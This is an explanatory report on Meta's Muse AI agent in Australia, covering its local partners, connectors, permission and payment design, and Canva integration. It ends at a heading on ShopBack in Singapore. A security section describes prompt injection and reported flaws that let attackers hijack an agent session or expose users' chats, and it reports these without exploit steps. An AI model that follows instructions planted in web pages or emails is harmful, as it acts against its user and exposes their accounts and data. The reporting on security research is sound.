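# Meta's Muse agent in Australia: its local connections for design, shopping, property, fitness and entertainment

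## What Meta announced for Australia in November 2026

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in other software, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and opened it to Australians in mid-November, with nine local partners: Canva, Domain, Kogan, MECCA, Officeworks, realestate.com.au, ShopBack, SWEAT and Ticketek. If the partnerships work as advertised, users will be able to ask Muse for a party invitation, a flat to rent or concert tickets, and it will use one of these companies' services.

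### What Muse is

A chatbot can draft an email for the user to send, while an agent can also send it. *Your next customer might be an AI agent with a budget*, an Australian news article from Dynamic Business, gives this example. It also cites the Australian Cyber Security Centre's definition, under which agentic AI connects to other software, then reasons, plans and acts there without a person approving each step. Muse largely fits this definition because it does much of a job unattended, but Meta has it stop for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as sending an email or paying for something.

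*Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's post announcing the American launch, describes an agent that opens a browser, fills in forms, negotiates for its user and keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta's examples include booking travel, getting a better price for a used car, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. Muse also stores what the user has told it. For instance, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or take account of friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. Each user's Muse runs on a separate computer in Meta's cloud, called Muse Secure VM, which has its own browser.

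All of that is Meta's account of its own product, and the post has no figures for how often such jobs succeed. ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop* reports that Meta conceded in September that Muse can still make mistakes, but maintained that it had reached the minimum safety threshold for release.

Meta uses the name Muse for its agent and also for its AI models Muse Spark, Muse Wonder and Muse Ember. The agent needs a model to run on, and in September that model was Muse Spark. Meta had released version 1.3 of Muse Spark on 2 September, six days before the agent. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the update would help pave the way for products such as personal agents. A copy of Meta's *Introducing Muse* on the press-release service WebWire links the words "Muse Spark"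 to the page for version 1.3, so the first American users very probably got that version. Whether Australians got the same model ten weeks later is unconfirmed.

### Launch date and access

Reports put the Australian launch on two different days, and both are probably right. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta Muse lands in a Chrome sidebar* on 20 November that Muse had gone live in Australia on Tuesday, the 17th, and cited Meta's announcement. The Dynamic Business article gives the date as 18 November. Sydney is 19 hours ahead of California in November, so anything Meta published after 5 am on Tuesday in California came out on Wednesday in Sydney.

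Muse came to Australia partway through a quick international expansion. It reached Canada on 18 September, according to *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026), which was published that day and quotes Meta's post about the launch. Japan followed on 23 October and Singapore on 28 October, according to *Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (Koh, 2026). A photo caption in Koh's article says Canada got Muse on 8 September, together with the United States, but that looks like a mistake. Muse reached Britain a week after Australia. *Meta Brings Its Muse AI Agent to the UK* (Levytam, 2026) describes support for local retailers and travel services there, so Australia is not the only country where Meta has paired Muse with local companies.

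Only adults may use Muse in Australia. Meta set the same limit in the United States, where the minimum age is 18 (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Australians can type to the agent or talk with it in real time through its iOS, Android and Mac apps or at muse.ai. Meta says support for its AI glasses will follow soon. A feature called Spaces turns a user's description of an idea into a custom page, such as a shopping hub.

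Meta offered Muse inside WhatsApp at the American launch, and Levytam lists WhatsApp for Britain, but Dynamic Business does not include it among the ways to use Muse in Australia. The countries may differ, or the reporting may have left it out. It is also unclear whether Australians can use the Chrome extension, which puts Muse in a sidebar of the user's browser. Wang announced the extension on 20 November and said 200,000 people were already using it, but Constantin's report of the announcement does not break that figure down by country.

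### Price

Meta uses the same wording for Australia as for the United States, saying that Muse is free for most of what people need and that those who want to do more can subscribe. That wording doesn't specify how much work the free version will do before a user has to pay.

No Australian price has appeared in coverage of the launch. In the US, subscriptions cost $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Wang told Axios that the vast majority of users should be able to stay within the free tier, and that subscriptions help cover the computing costs of "real power users". In September, ChannelNews gave its Australian readers the same prices in US dollars, citing Reuters.

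Reported prices in India give a weak hint of what Meta might charge elsewhere. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* (2026) listed the two paid plans, Power and Max, at 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month, figures Meta had not confirmed. The more expensive plan would cost five times as much as the other, the same ratio as in the United States. If Meta uses similar prices across countries, Australians can expect to pay about the local equivalent of US$20 and US$100, but that is a guess from one unconfirmed report.

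Axios reported that Muse carries no advertising, but Wang said Meta was exploring "commerce opportunities" that could bring in revenue beyond subscriptions. He was not speaking specifically about Australia. Still, four of the nine local partners are shopping businesses, and it would be useful to know whether Meta earns anything when Muse sends them a customer.

### The nine local partners

Each partner supplied an executive's statement for the launch, and Dynamic Business printed all nine. The last column of the table uses the executives' own verbs, because "compare", "explore" and "book" mean quite different things.

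| Partner | Category | What the company does | Task in the executive's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva | Design | Runs an online tool for making graphics, slides and documents | Make an invitation or a social media image; turn meeting notes into a proposal deck |
| Kogan | Shopping | Sells electronics and household goods online | Compare products on specs, features and price |
| MECCA | Shopping | Sells cosmetics and skincare | Explore and discover beauty |
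| Officeworks | Shopping | Sells office and school supplies | Discover and access products, which the company is "exploring" |
| ShopBack | Shopping | Gives members cashback on purchases at other shops | No specific task |
| realestate.com.au | Property | Lists homes for sale and rent; part of REA Group | Surface listings; find a home to buy or rent |
| Domain | Property | Lists homes for sale and rent | Surface matching homes; get a quick read on suburbs |
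| SWEAT | Fitness | Offers workout programs through an app | No specific task |
| Ticketek | Entertainment | Sells tickets to concerts, sport and shows | Find and book events |

Canva's statement is the most concrete of the nine, because Bryant Lee, its head of partnerships, named finished products: an invitation, an image and a slide deck. The statements from the two property sites are nearly as clear, but they describe a smaller task. To "surface" a listing means to find it and show it. Neither site's executive mentioned booking an inspection, applying for a lease or making an offer, so the person looking for a home would presumably still do all of that.

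The retailers were vague about what Muse will do for their customers. Kogan's marketing chief, Karl Winther, said that agents like Muse "shop the same way" as careful customers do, by comparing specifications and prices, and that this suits Kogan because comparison wins it customers. His statement describes how an agent chooses products but does not quite commit Kogan to letting Muse place an order. Sarah Kearney of MECCA spoke of helping customers explore and discover. Andy Mossop of Officeworks was more cautious still and mostly expressed interest, saying his company is looking forward to exploring how AI could make products easier to find.

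Two of the statements describe no task for Muse. Justin Lee, ShopBack's product chief, said that web pages were designed for human readers and not for agents that need to do things on them. He added that ShopBack goes where its members shop, which now includes their AI agent. The quotation from Damien Mavroudis, who runs SWEAT, is about the company's own use of AI to improve its service and develop new offerings, and does not mention Muse.

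Ticketek's Karen Chapple was the only executive to use a verb that involves a transaction, saying that venues benefit "when fans can find and book more easily". She did not say that Muse will complete the booking itself.

Meta's claims for Muse go further than its partners' do. Will Easton, who heads Meta in Australia and New Zealand, spoke of "finding and buying the perfect gift" and of planning and booking a holiday. Read alongside the partner list, this could suggest that Muse will buy from Kogan or MECCA, but none of the nine statements directly supports that. Their silence doesn't prove that it can't, since launch quotations are advertising and an executive may leave out a working feature that sounds dull. The table is still best read as a list of intentions, because the statements are promises made on launch day, not reports from people who had tried the connections. Meta itself says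 the local features will arrive progressively, some of them after the launch.

### The general connectors

Australians also get connections unrelated to the nine companies. Meta calls these connections "connectors". Each one lets Muse read from or act in an outside service once the user allows it. Dynamic Business gives the fullest list for Australia.

The everyday connections are Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Contacts, Instagram and OpenTable. Meta says Muse can use them to manage email, coordinate schedules, draw on posts the user has saved and make restaurant reservations. Users can let Muse read their email without letting it send any. Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user keeps the accounts in the same Accounts Centre, Meta's shared settings page.

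Constantin, drawing on a WIRED article, described Instagram users who ask Muse to find the accounts that don't follow them back and unfollow them, a use Meta did not include in its launch material. One user told WIRED he had not believed Muse could do this until he tried. This is an anecdote and, as far as the report shows, not from Australia. Still, it is evidence of Muse acting inside an outside service at a user's request, which the nine partners' launch-day statements cannot provide.

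The connectors for shopping and events are these:

- **Shopify**, whose software runs many companies' online shops. Muse can help find products from Shopify merchants and take the chosen items through checkout, with the user's approval.
- **Stripe Link and Shop Pay**, which are ways to pay and not places to shop. Link issues a single-use virtual card for the amount the user has approved. Shop Pay was still "coming soon" when Meta launched Muse in September.
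- **Ticketmaster**, where Muse can discover concerts and sports events and compare tickets and seats.

The wording here is more definite than in most of the partners' statements, since "make a reservation" and "take through checkout" describe completed transactions. For Australians who want Muse to buy a product, the announced route from search to payment is therefore clearer at a shop that uses Shopify than at Kogan, MECCA or Officeworks, even though Meta chose to highlight those three for Australian shoppers.

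The reverse is true for tickets. Muse is to work with both Ticketmaster and Ticketek, which compete in Australia. Meta promises discovery and comparison for Ticketmaster, the general connector, but mentions booking for Ticketek, the local partner.

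## How Muse connects to a service, asks permission and pays

Muse can use an outside company's service through a connector, which exchanges data directly with the company's software, or by opening the company's website in its own browser and clicking through the pages as a person would. Either way, a separate system called Sentinel checks what Muse is about to send. Meta has described this design in some detail, and outside researchers have been testing it since September and have found weaknesses.

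### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman in Brisbane types, "Find my mother a teapot for under $80 and get it to her by Friday." Her phone sends the message over a secure connection to her own Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine, or VM, is a sealed-off share of a larger computer that works like a separate computer. The fullest account of what happens inside the Secure VM is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) by Tarek Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division.

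Muse first sends some data out of the VM to the AI model that works out a plan. Other models inspect the request and the answer on the way, partly to catch signs that somebody is trying to take control of the agent. The plan here might be to search several shops, rule out those that can't deliver by Friday, put the best teapot in a cart and ask before paying. On bigger jobs, Muse can start helper agents, called subagents, to work on different parts at the same time.

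Muse then does the work inside what Sheasha calls the runtime cell, one of two isolated zones in the VM. The cell contains the agent program, its tools and the user's working files. The other zone holds security services and the more sensitive data. Meta separated the zones because the cell handles text written by strangers, such as web pages and incoming emails, some of which may be hostile. A program that gained full administrator rights inside the cell would still not have them outside it.

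Anything that leaves the VM has to pass Sentinel. Axios reported at the launch that Muse can propose an action, but Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the action. A search for teapots would probably go through automatically, but the purchase should trigger a request for approval. That request may arrive long after the woman has closed the app. If she agrees, Muse pays and reports back.

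Afterwards she can look through an audit trail, which Meta says shows everything Muse has done and plans to do. The planned actions are the more useful part, because reading them gives her a chance to stop a mistake.

### Connectors and the browser

A connector uses a company's application programming interface (API), a set of requests that the company's software accepts from other programs. To find a restaurant table through an API, a program sends the date, time and number of guests, and gets back a list of free tables. On the restaurant's website, which is designed for people, Muse has to find the calendar, click the right day and read the answer off the screen.

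The API is usually more reliable because a redesign of the website doesn't break it. It also gives the company more control. A property site, for instance, could let an agent search listings through the API but not submit a lease application. The browser can in principle do whatever the user could do on the site, and it doesn't need the company's cooperation, though the company can try to block it.

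Dominguez (2026), in *Muse Just Beat ChatGPT's Launch 3-to-1*, reports that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site within two weeks of the American launch, citing data security concerns. Koh was still reporting pushback from retailers when Muse reached Singapore at the end of October. One benefit of Meta's Australian partnerships may be that those companies won't block its agent.

Meta did much of the work of building the first connectors. Sheasha says Meta's engineers worked with each provider to integrate the API, then wrote "skills", detailed instructions for Muse on how to use the connection well. The API determines what Muse can request, while a skill might include, for example, an instruction to check the delivery date before adding anything to a cart.

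Meta opened connectors to outside developers around 18 September, ten days after the American launch. According to *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac* (Hutchinson, 2026), a developer applies to link an app to Muse, and Meta may then list the app in Muse's directory, where users connect their own accounts. Dominguez describes the platform as open to any developer with an API, so a shop with only a website would presumably need to build one first.

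Muse can also write its own connector if a service has an API or a command-line tool, which is a program that takes typed commands. Muse could therefore use a company's public API even if the company hadn't applied to Meta. It isn't clear which of these routes each of the nine Australian partners has taken. An official connector is the most likely, but a partnership announcement doesn't prove that one is working.

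### What the user allows

Users decide how much Muse may do in each service they connect. For example, they can give it read-only access to their email. They can narrow Muse's access later or disconnect the service.

Even read-only access to email carries risks. An inbox contains bills, medical appointments and password-reset messages, and anyone who knows the address can add text to it. Withholding permission to send makes sense for a user who mainly worries about embarrassing emails going out in their name. It does less to limit what Muse might learn from the inbox or what a stranger's email might get it to do. For those risks, the user depends on Sentinel.

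Muse connects to Facebook, Instagram and Threads automatically unless the user prevents it, which fits poorly with Meta's statement that people choose which apps Muse connects to. Many people put their accounts in the same Accounts Centre years before Muse existed, for reasons such as keeping the same profile picture on two apps.

Users who want to keep Instagram away from Muse may have two options. Meta says they can disconnect any service, which should include Meta's own. They can also remove the Instagram account from the shared Accounts Center. Meta's *How to add or remove an account from Accounts Center* explains that in the Meta AI app, users open Settings, then Accounts Center, then Manage accounts, and choose the account to move out. These instructions do not mention Muse, and removing an account also ends unrelated features such as profile syncing.

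The Mac app, which is available in Australia, lets Muse work on the user's computer as well as with online services. With permission, Muse can tidy a downloads folder, find a lost file or summarise messages and notes. Hutchinson reports that users can let it read all their data sources and tools. This is convenient, but it means an agent in Meta's cloud can access files that were previously stored only on the user's computer.

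### Passwords and payment

Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods but cannot see them. When a user enters a password, even directly into Muse's browser, it goes into secure storage, and the system can then log in at Muse's request. Meta also promised support for the password manager 1Password, so that Muse could use logins a person already keeps there.

This protects quite well against a hostile web page that tries to get Muse to reveal passwords, such as the user's bank password, because Muse doesn't have them. It protects much less against somebody who takes control of the agent, because that person can use the logged-in accounts without knowing any passwords.

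For payments, Meta relies mainly on Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. The user stores a real card with Link, and Muse pays with Link's single-use virtual cards, so neither Muse nor the shop gets the real card number.

Suppose the teapot costs $64 and delivery costs $9.50 (illustrative figures, not from Meta or Stripe). Muse asks the woman to approve $73.50. She agrees, and Link issues a card number with a $73.50 limit. Muse enters the number at the checkout, the shop charges $73.50 to it, and Link collects the same amount from her real card. If someone later stole the card number from the shop's records, it would no longer work.

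If the delivery charge rises to $15.90 between her approval and checkout, the total becomes $79.90. That is $6.40 over the card's limit, so the payment should fail. Muse would have to ask her again, even though the total is still under the $80 she first mentioned.

The limit caps the loss from a bad purchase, but it doesn't prevent bad purchases below that amount. If Muse chose a teapot that holds only one cup, or a shop that never sends anything, the $73.50 payment would still go through. Link's purchase protections may help. Meta says Muse is the first AI agent they cover, and that they include lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. However, Meta announced them for the American launch and has not confirmed that Australians get the same terms. Legal liability for an agent's wrong purchase is a separate question.

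Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, is the other payment method in Meta's plans. It stores a shopper's card and delivery address and fills them in automatically at participating shops. Meta's launch post does not explain whether Shop Pay would give Muse a card with a fixed limit, as Link does, or charge the stored card. The difference matters to users deciding how far to trust an agent with money.

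### What security researchers have found

The most discussed security risk for agents such as Muse is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Meta acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the model was susceptible to such attacks when it worked as an agent, as were many competing models. The report covers a version of Muse Spark older than 1.3, so the current model may resist them better. Sheasha says Meta trained the model to recognise prompt injection and designed the rest of the system on the assumption that an attack might succeed.

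Meta pays outsiders to look for flaws. On the day of the American launch, it opened its bug bounty program to everyone, with rewards of up to US$300,000. A successful prompt injection that affects a single user can earn up to US$130,000. The size of that reward suggests that Meta considers such an attack difficult, though the offer also shows that it expects some people to succeed.

The first widely reported flaw was in the Mac app. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who used to work for NASA and the US National Security Agency, disclosed it on 21 September. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains that malicious software already running on a user's Mac could steal the digital key that controls the agent without special permissions. Wardle demonstrated the risk by using a hijacked Muse session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona.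 Meta fixed the app within a day.

An attacker would first have had to get malicious software onto the Mac, which is already a serious compromise. The flaw meant that the break-in could then spread through Muse to a phone, and presumably to any services the user had connected. The attacker didn't need to learn a password, so Meta's careful handling of passwords would not have stopped the attack. The flaw was fixed about two months before the Australian launch.

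A second flaw, more central to Meta's design, emerged within days. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that an outside researcher had used the bounty program to disclose a way for an attacker to get into a user's dedicated virtual machine, where Meta keeps the user's data and credentials. Meta responded with clearer safety warnings, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). Warnings protect users less than a repair would, because they depend on users recognising a risky situation, and Meta has advertised Muse as needing no technical experience.

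The third report is the most relevant to Australians because it appeared on 24 November, a week after Muse opened in Australia. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats with the agent. Those chats may be as revealing as an inbox because Muse is meant to remember what its user cares about.

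That makes three separate findings in the first eleven weeks. Muse may be unusually leaky, or its large bounties and millions of downloads may attract unusually many people looking for leaks. Both are probably partly true. Giving each user a separate computer helps keep one user's agent away from another's, but it is not enough to secure Muse, because two of the three flaws offered a way to reach an individual user's machine or chats from outside.

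Columbus found that companies' security teams have no central way to see what Muse can access, so an employee could connect a work calendar or inbox to the agent without the employer knowing.

### Training, advertising and the encrypted version

By default, Meta can use what people send to its models, including for training, but users can opt out. This is compatible with the promise of a private computer because the user's files stay in the VM. Some text still has to leave the VM so that the model can work out what to do next, so the opt-out matters even to people who fully trust the VM.

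Meta also says it does not share conversations or data from the VM with its advertising systems. This is a meaningful commitment from a company that makes most of its money from advertising, but as worded it covers only data from Muse. Many online shops send Meta records of purchases to measure whether their advertisements work, and nothing in the commitment suggests they would stop when an agent places the order.

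In September, Meta promised to introduce a stricter version, Muse Confidential VM, later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole VM, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read the contents. Axios reported the same target, and by early December Meta had less than a month left to meet it. The launch post doesn't explain how a model that runs outside the VM would process a conversation that Meta cannot read. Until Meta explains this, it is hard to tell how much of a user's activity the encryption would hide.

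### Australian cyber security guidance and privacy law

The main trade-off in Muse's design is that every approval makes the agent safer but a little less useful. The trade-off follows from the definition of agentic AI that Dynamic Business cited for Australian business owners, which comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security. Meta limits the loss of usefulness by having Muse ask only about sensitive actions.

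Many actions fall between a purchase and a harmless search. An enquiry to a real estate agent is free, but it can pass on a renter's name, phone number and income. Cancelling a booking involves no purchase but can still be expensive. How well Meta's approach meets the concern behind the Centre's definition depends largely on which of these actions Sentinel requires the user's permission for, and Meta's launch post doesn't give a full list.

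Australia has no privacy law specifically for personal agents, so the general law, the Privacy Act 1988, applies. It covers foreign companies that do business in Australia, wherever they keep their computers. Broadly, it requires a company to collect only the personal information it reasonably needs, to use it for the purpose it was collected for or one the person would reasonably expect, and to take reasonable steps to keep it secure. People can ask to see what a company holds about them and have errors corrected.

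Meta has at least a partial answer to each of these duties. For security, it can point to the isolated VM and Sentinel. It can also point to the "forget" command, which lets a user make Muse drop something it has learned. Training is harder to justify, because a person who asks Muse to move a dental appointment may not expect the request to help improve a future model, and a default that applies until the user finds the right setting is weaker evidence of agreement than a yes to a clear question at the start.

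The Act also requires companies to tell people about a data breach that is likely to cause them serious harm. It would not normally require them to disclose a flaw that a researcher reports before anyone exploits it, so Australians may learn about problems like those found in September from the press, or not at all.

The most awkward questions concern people who never signed up, such as the dinner guests in Meta's own example, whose dietary restrictions Muse remembers. A restriction can reveal a person's illness or religion. The Act treats both as sensitive information, which a company generally needs consent to collect, and the guests haven't given any. The host doesn't breach the Act by mentioning the restrictions, because it doesn't cover what individuals do in their personal and household affairs. Whether Meta breaches it depends on whether Meta "holds" information that is stored in a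 user's private VM on Meta's computers. Meta would have a better argument that it doesn't if the user alone had the key.

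## Making designs with Canva

Canva is an Australian company that makes online software for designing invitations, posters, slides and short videos, mostly for people with no design training. Through Canva's connector, Muse can make a design in the user's own Canva account, where the user can edit it by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that Canva has more than 265 million users and claims $4 billion in revenue for 2025.

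In a Canva invitation, the start time is normally a separate piece of text, so a host who spots a mistake in it can fix it in a few seconds. Many AI tools can draw an invitation without Canva, but they usually return a flat picture. To correct the time, the host has to ask for a new picture, and other details may change.

### The three uses Canva names

The dinner invitation is the easiest of the three uses that Canva's Bryant Lee named at the launch, because the host knows the date, time and address and can check them quickly.

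A social media asset is a picture or short video for a post. The facts it has to include are often simple, but platforms use different image shapes. A square Instagram post has to become a tall image of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels to fill an Instagram Story, and the change may leave the headline badly placed, so somebody still has to check each version.

The proposal deck is much harder because Muse has to find the meeting notes, work out what the customer asked for and write the slides before the layout matters. Canva already offered a similar connection to Fireflies AI, a meeting-notes service, that automatically turns notes and action items into designs.

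Lee also promised that the deck would be "on-brand". Canva usually does this with a Brand Kit, which stores a company's logo, colours and fonts, and which Canva brought to ChatGPT and Claude in February. In a report by Manila Bulletin (2026), the marketing chief of the property company eXp Realty said its real estate agents could now turn a text prompt into a branded visual in seconds. This endorsement from a Canva customer concerns speed and appearance. A deck can have the right logo on every slide and still offer a discount that the client only asked about, so someone who was in the meeting should read it before it goes out.

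### Availability outside Australia

Canva's connector is Australian in that Canva is an Australian company, but Muse users elsewhere had it first. On 29 September, seven weeks before Muse opened in Australia, Quintet (2026) reported in *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada* that Muse supported Canva for small businesses in Canada. In late November, Paul (2026), in *Canva opens its Model Context Protocol to all AI agents*, listed Muse with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the assistants in which people already use Canva's tools. His account of Canva's announcement mentions no country restrictions.

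The connector therefore probably works wherever Muse does, which is still only a handful of countries. But neither report quotes Meta or Canva saying so, and the ordinary Australian version could lack a connector that the Canadian small-business version has. Lee's statement doesn't mention anything that only Australians will get.

### Operations and paid plans

Canva offers its design tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside software and data. An agent that connects to Canva's MCP server gets a list of tools, such as "generate a design" or "export a design", and can call the one it needs. Because MCP is a standard, Canva can offer much the same tools to many assistants.

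Canva announced the server in June 2025, together with a connector for ChatGPT (Canva, 2025). By August 2026, Canva listed 21 assistants and other tools that could connect. The closest to Muse is probably Perplexity Computer, another personal agent. 9to5Mac's *Canva launches Perplexity Computer connector* describes it turning prompts and data into editable Canva designs on its own.

In November, Canva dropped the waitlist for its server and opened it to every developer. According to Canva figures reported by Paul, use of the server rose 93% from September to October, and nearly 500,000 people signed up for Canva through it in a month. Paul's report doesn't break the figures down by assistant, so they don't show how much of the growth, if any, came from Muse, which launched in the United States in early September. The figures also don't measure the quality of the designs.

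Canva's *MCP tools and rate limits* lists the subscription each tool needs. The table below groups the main tools and adds what Canva has said about Muse.

| Operation | Example | Canva plan needed | Named for Muse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a design | Make a birthday card from a description | Any, including Free | Yes, in Lee's statement |
| Edit a design | Correct the time on a poster | Any | No |
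| Comment on a design | Reply to a colleague's feedback | Any | No |
| Use a Brand Kit | Apply a company's logo and colours | Pro or above | Only implied, by "on-brand" |
| Fill a template | Make one invitation per guest from a list | Paid, but Canva's pages disagree on which plans | No |
| Resize | Turn a square post into a Story | Pro or above, with a limited trial on Free | No |
| Export | Save as PDF, PNG, JPG, PowerPoint or MP4 | Any, with better quality on Pro | No |

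Only the first row is confirmed for Muse, and only by an executive's promise on launch day. The other rows probably apply too, since Muse reportedly uses the same server as the other assistants, but Canva warns that the available actions vary between assistants. In Claude, for instance, Canva has combined nine design tools into two and added the ability to insert text and pages. Canva advises asking the assistant what it can do, and opening the design in Canva for anything it can't.

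Canva's autofill feature takes data the user supplies, such as a guest list, and puts each item in the right place on a template. The information about which plans include it is inconsistent. The list of tools puts autofill on Pro and above, but Canva's page of example prompts restricts it to Enterprise, the plan for large organisations. On its set-up page, Canva offers autofill on every plan except Free and Pro Lite, and says usage limits will come later. All three pages exclude free accounts. Anyone thinking of paying for Canva just to have Muse fill in templates should first check that their plan includes autofill.

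Lee's first two uses should therefore work with a free Canva account, at least for simple designs. The on-brand deck probably needs a paid account, unless the user adds the logo and colours by hand.

Free users may also run into limits on how much they can make. Generating a design can use part of a Canva account's monthly AI allowance, and once that runs out, AI-powered actions may pause until it refreshes. Canva notes that the assistant may have its own limits, so someone using the free versions of both Muse and Canva could be stopped by a limit on one while still having allowance left on the other.

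### An invitation from request to email

Suppose a man in Hobart types, "Make an invitation for dinner at my place on Saturday 12 December at 7, and email it to the book club." The steps come from Canva's documentation for AI assistants in general, so Muse may handle some of them differently.

If he hasn't connected Canva yet, he signs in to his account and agrees to the access Muse requests. Muse then sends Canva's design generator a description of the invitation. Canva's *Usage policy* tells developers that generating a design may take up to 60 seconds. The server has a separate tool for turning a "candidate" into an editable design, so either he or Muse may choose between drafts.

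The draft he gets has paper lanterns round the edge and reads "Saturday 12 December, 7 am". It also has no address, because he wrote "my place" and Muse didn't have his address. People tend to look at the picture first, so the wrong time is easy to miss. The missing address is even easier to miss because nothing on the page shows that it's missing.

He can open the design in Canva, change "am" to "pm" and type in the address himself, whether or not Muse has the editing tools. If Muse has them, he can ask it to make the corrections instead. Muse would open an editing session through Canva's server, make the changes, and then either save them or cancel the session. It can also fetch a small preview image. If Muse shows him the preview before saving, he can catch a bad edit in time.

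Next, Muse exports the invitation, perhaps as a PDF. This may fail if the lanterns are a premium element, which Canva charges for. He would then have to pay or swap them for free artwork. If the export works, Muse receives a download link. Canva notes that such links expire, so Muse should attach the file itself to the email instead of sending guests the link.

The PDF also doesn't update when the design changes. If he notices the wrong time after the export and corrects it in Canva, the invitation attached to the draft email will still give the dinner time as 7 am. Muse has to export the design again and replace the attachment.

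If he has let Muse send from his Gmail account, it asks for his approval before sending the email. This is his last chance to check the invitation, so he should open the attachment as well as read the message. He should also check the recipients, because "the book club" might mean the eight people who came last month or an old list that includes someone who left after a row.

Meta's executives acknowledged at the American launch that people may approve requests by reflex, Axios reported. An approval button protects the host only if he checks what he is approving, and he may not look closely at a pretty invitation that seems finished.

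### Shared designs and business accounts

Many Canva files have several owners, and a connected assistant has only the permissions of the person using it. GeekRadar's *Canva opens its design tools to more AI assistants* (2026) gives the example of a concert poster whose door time changes after the first proof has gone out. A designer with permission to edit the file can have the assistant correct the time. A promoter with a view-only link can make the same request, but the assistant can't change the original.

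This prevents people from using Muse to bypass Canva's permissions, but it doesn't protect a shared file from a careless colleague who has permission to edit it. For designs that other people rely on, it is safer to ask Muse to copy the design and edit the copy, if it has a tool for that.

Comments on shared designs are another possible route for prompt injection, if Muse can read them. The risk is probably small when three colleagues share a file, and larger when anyone with the link can open it.

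Employees may not be able to decide for themselves whether to connect Muse to their company's Canva account. An administrator of a Canva team can switch off connections to AI assistants for everyone, and existing connections then stop working. This gives employers some of the control they lack over Muse in general. As of August, however, Canva had no way to allow one assistant and block another, so a company that wanted its designers to use ChatGPT with Canva had to allow the other assistants too.

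Canva also sets rules for the companies that build these connections. An assistant may not fetch a user's designs on a schedule or in the background unless the user has opted in. A shop owner who wants a new sales deck from Muse every Monday would have to agree to that explicitly. Outside assistants may use Brand Kits only for Canva designs, so Muse couldn't use a shop's Canva colours and fonts on a page it builds in Spaces.

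The rule on AI training is harder to reconcile with Meta's opt-out approach. Canva bars outside companies from training AI models on its data, including users' prompts and finished designs. If the rule applies to Muse in full, Meta has to keep Canva material out of its training data even for users who haven't opted out. But a written agreement between the two companies would override the policy, and the terms of their partnership are not public.

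## Shopping with Kogan, MECCA, Officeworks and ShopBack

Kogan, MECCA and Officeworks sell goods, while ShopBack sends its members to other companies' shops and pays them part of the commission it earns. Mistakes cost more in shopping than in Canva. For example, if a fridge is too tall for its alcove, someone has to pay to transport it back.

More information is available about ShopBack's connector than about the other three, because it opened in Singapore almost three weeks before Muse reached Australia. The launch announcement is almost the only source on the Kogan, MECCA and Officeworks connectors.

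### What the three retailers have announced

Meta announced Kogan, a Melbourne company that sells mostly online, as a partner for buying electronics and appliances. These products suit an agent well. If someone wants a washing machine no more than 60 cm wide that holds at least 8 kg and costs less than $700, Muse can check each number against a listing. It can also use the model number to confirm that two shops are selling the same machine.

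It is less clear how much of Kogan's shop the connector will cover. Kogan sells its own stock and also hosts outside sellers, who may have different delivery times and returns policies. It also has a paid membership with special prices, so an agent that has only the public prices could wrongly tell a member that another shop is cheaper.

MECCA is the partner for beauty products, which are harder to choose by specification. Two foundations can have the same volume, price and sun protection, but only one may match the customer's skin. Sarah Kearney, MECCA's chief loyalty officer, said the partnership would add "curation, personalisation and expertise", so MECCA may plan to give Muse advice as well as a product list. The safest early use would be a repeat order, such as the same foundation in the same shade. MECCA hasn't promised repeat ordering or said whether purchases through Muse will count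 towards loyalty rewards.

Nobody has specified a task for Muse at Officeworks. Andy Mossop's statement mentions people preparing for school or running a business, but only as customers the technology might one day help. Constantin lists Officeworks and Kogan among the partners whose features will follow gradually. Neither company has announced a specific task, though useful possibilities include turning a school's stationery list into a full cart or reordering the right printer cartridge.

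An Australian who asks Muse for printer paper might still get it from Officeworks, because Muse's browser can visit the shop's website without any partnership. PPC Land, an advertising news site, describes how this works in its 2026 report on the American launch. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found three ways for it to check out:

- In browser mode, Muse fills in the shop's ordinary payment form.
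- In Shopify mode, it exchanges data directly with shops that run on Shopify's software.
- In Stripe Link mode, it uses Link at shops that already take payments through Stripe.

Each method lets the user allow or deny the purchase. Someone who declines all three can pay on the shop's website. Kaziukėnas concluded that Muse picks the most direct method the shop supports, with browser mode as the fallback. He was looking at the American version on its first day, and a partner's connector could work differently.

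The Australian retailers may be planning something similar to Meta's British launch. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) lists 14 retail and travel partners there, including Marks & Spencer, Currys and Argos, and says the new channel lets people discover products, compare offers and complete purchases.

### ShopBack's connector in Singapore

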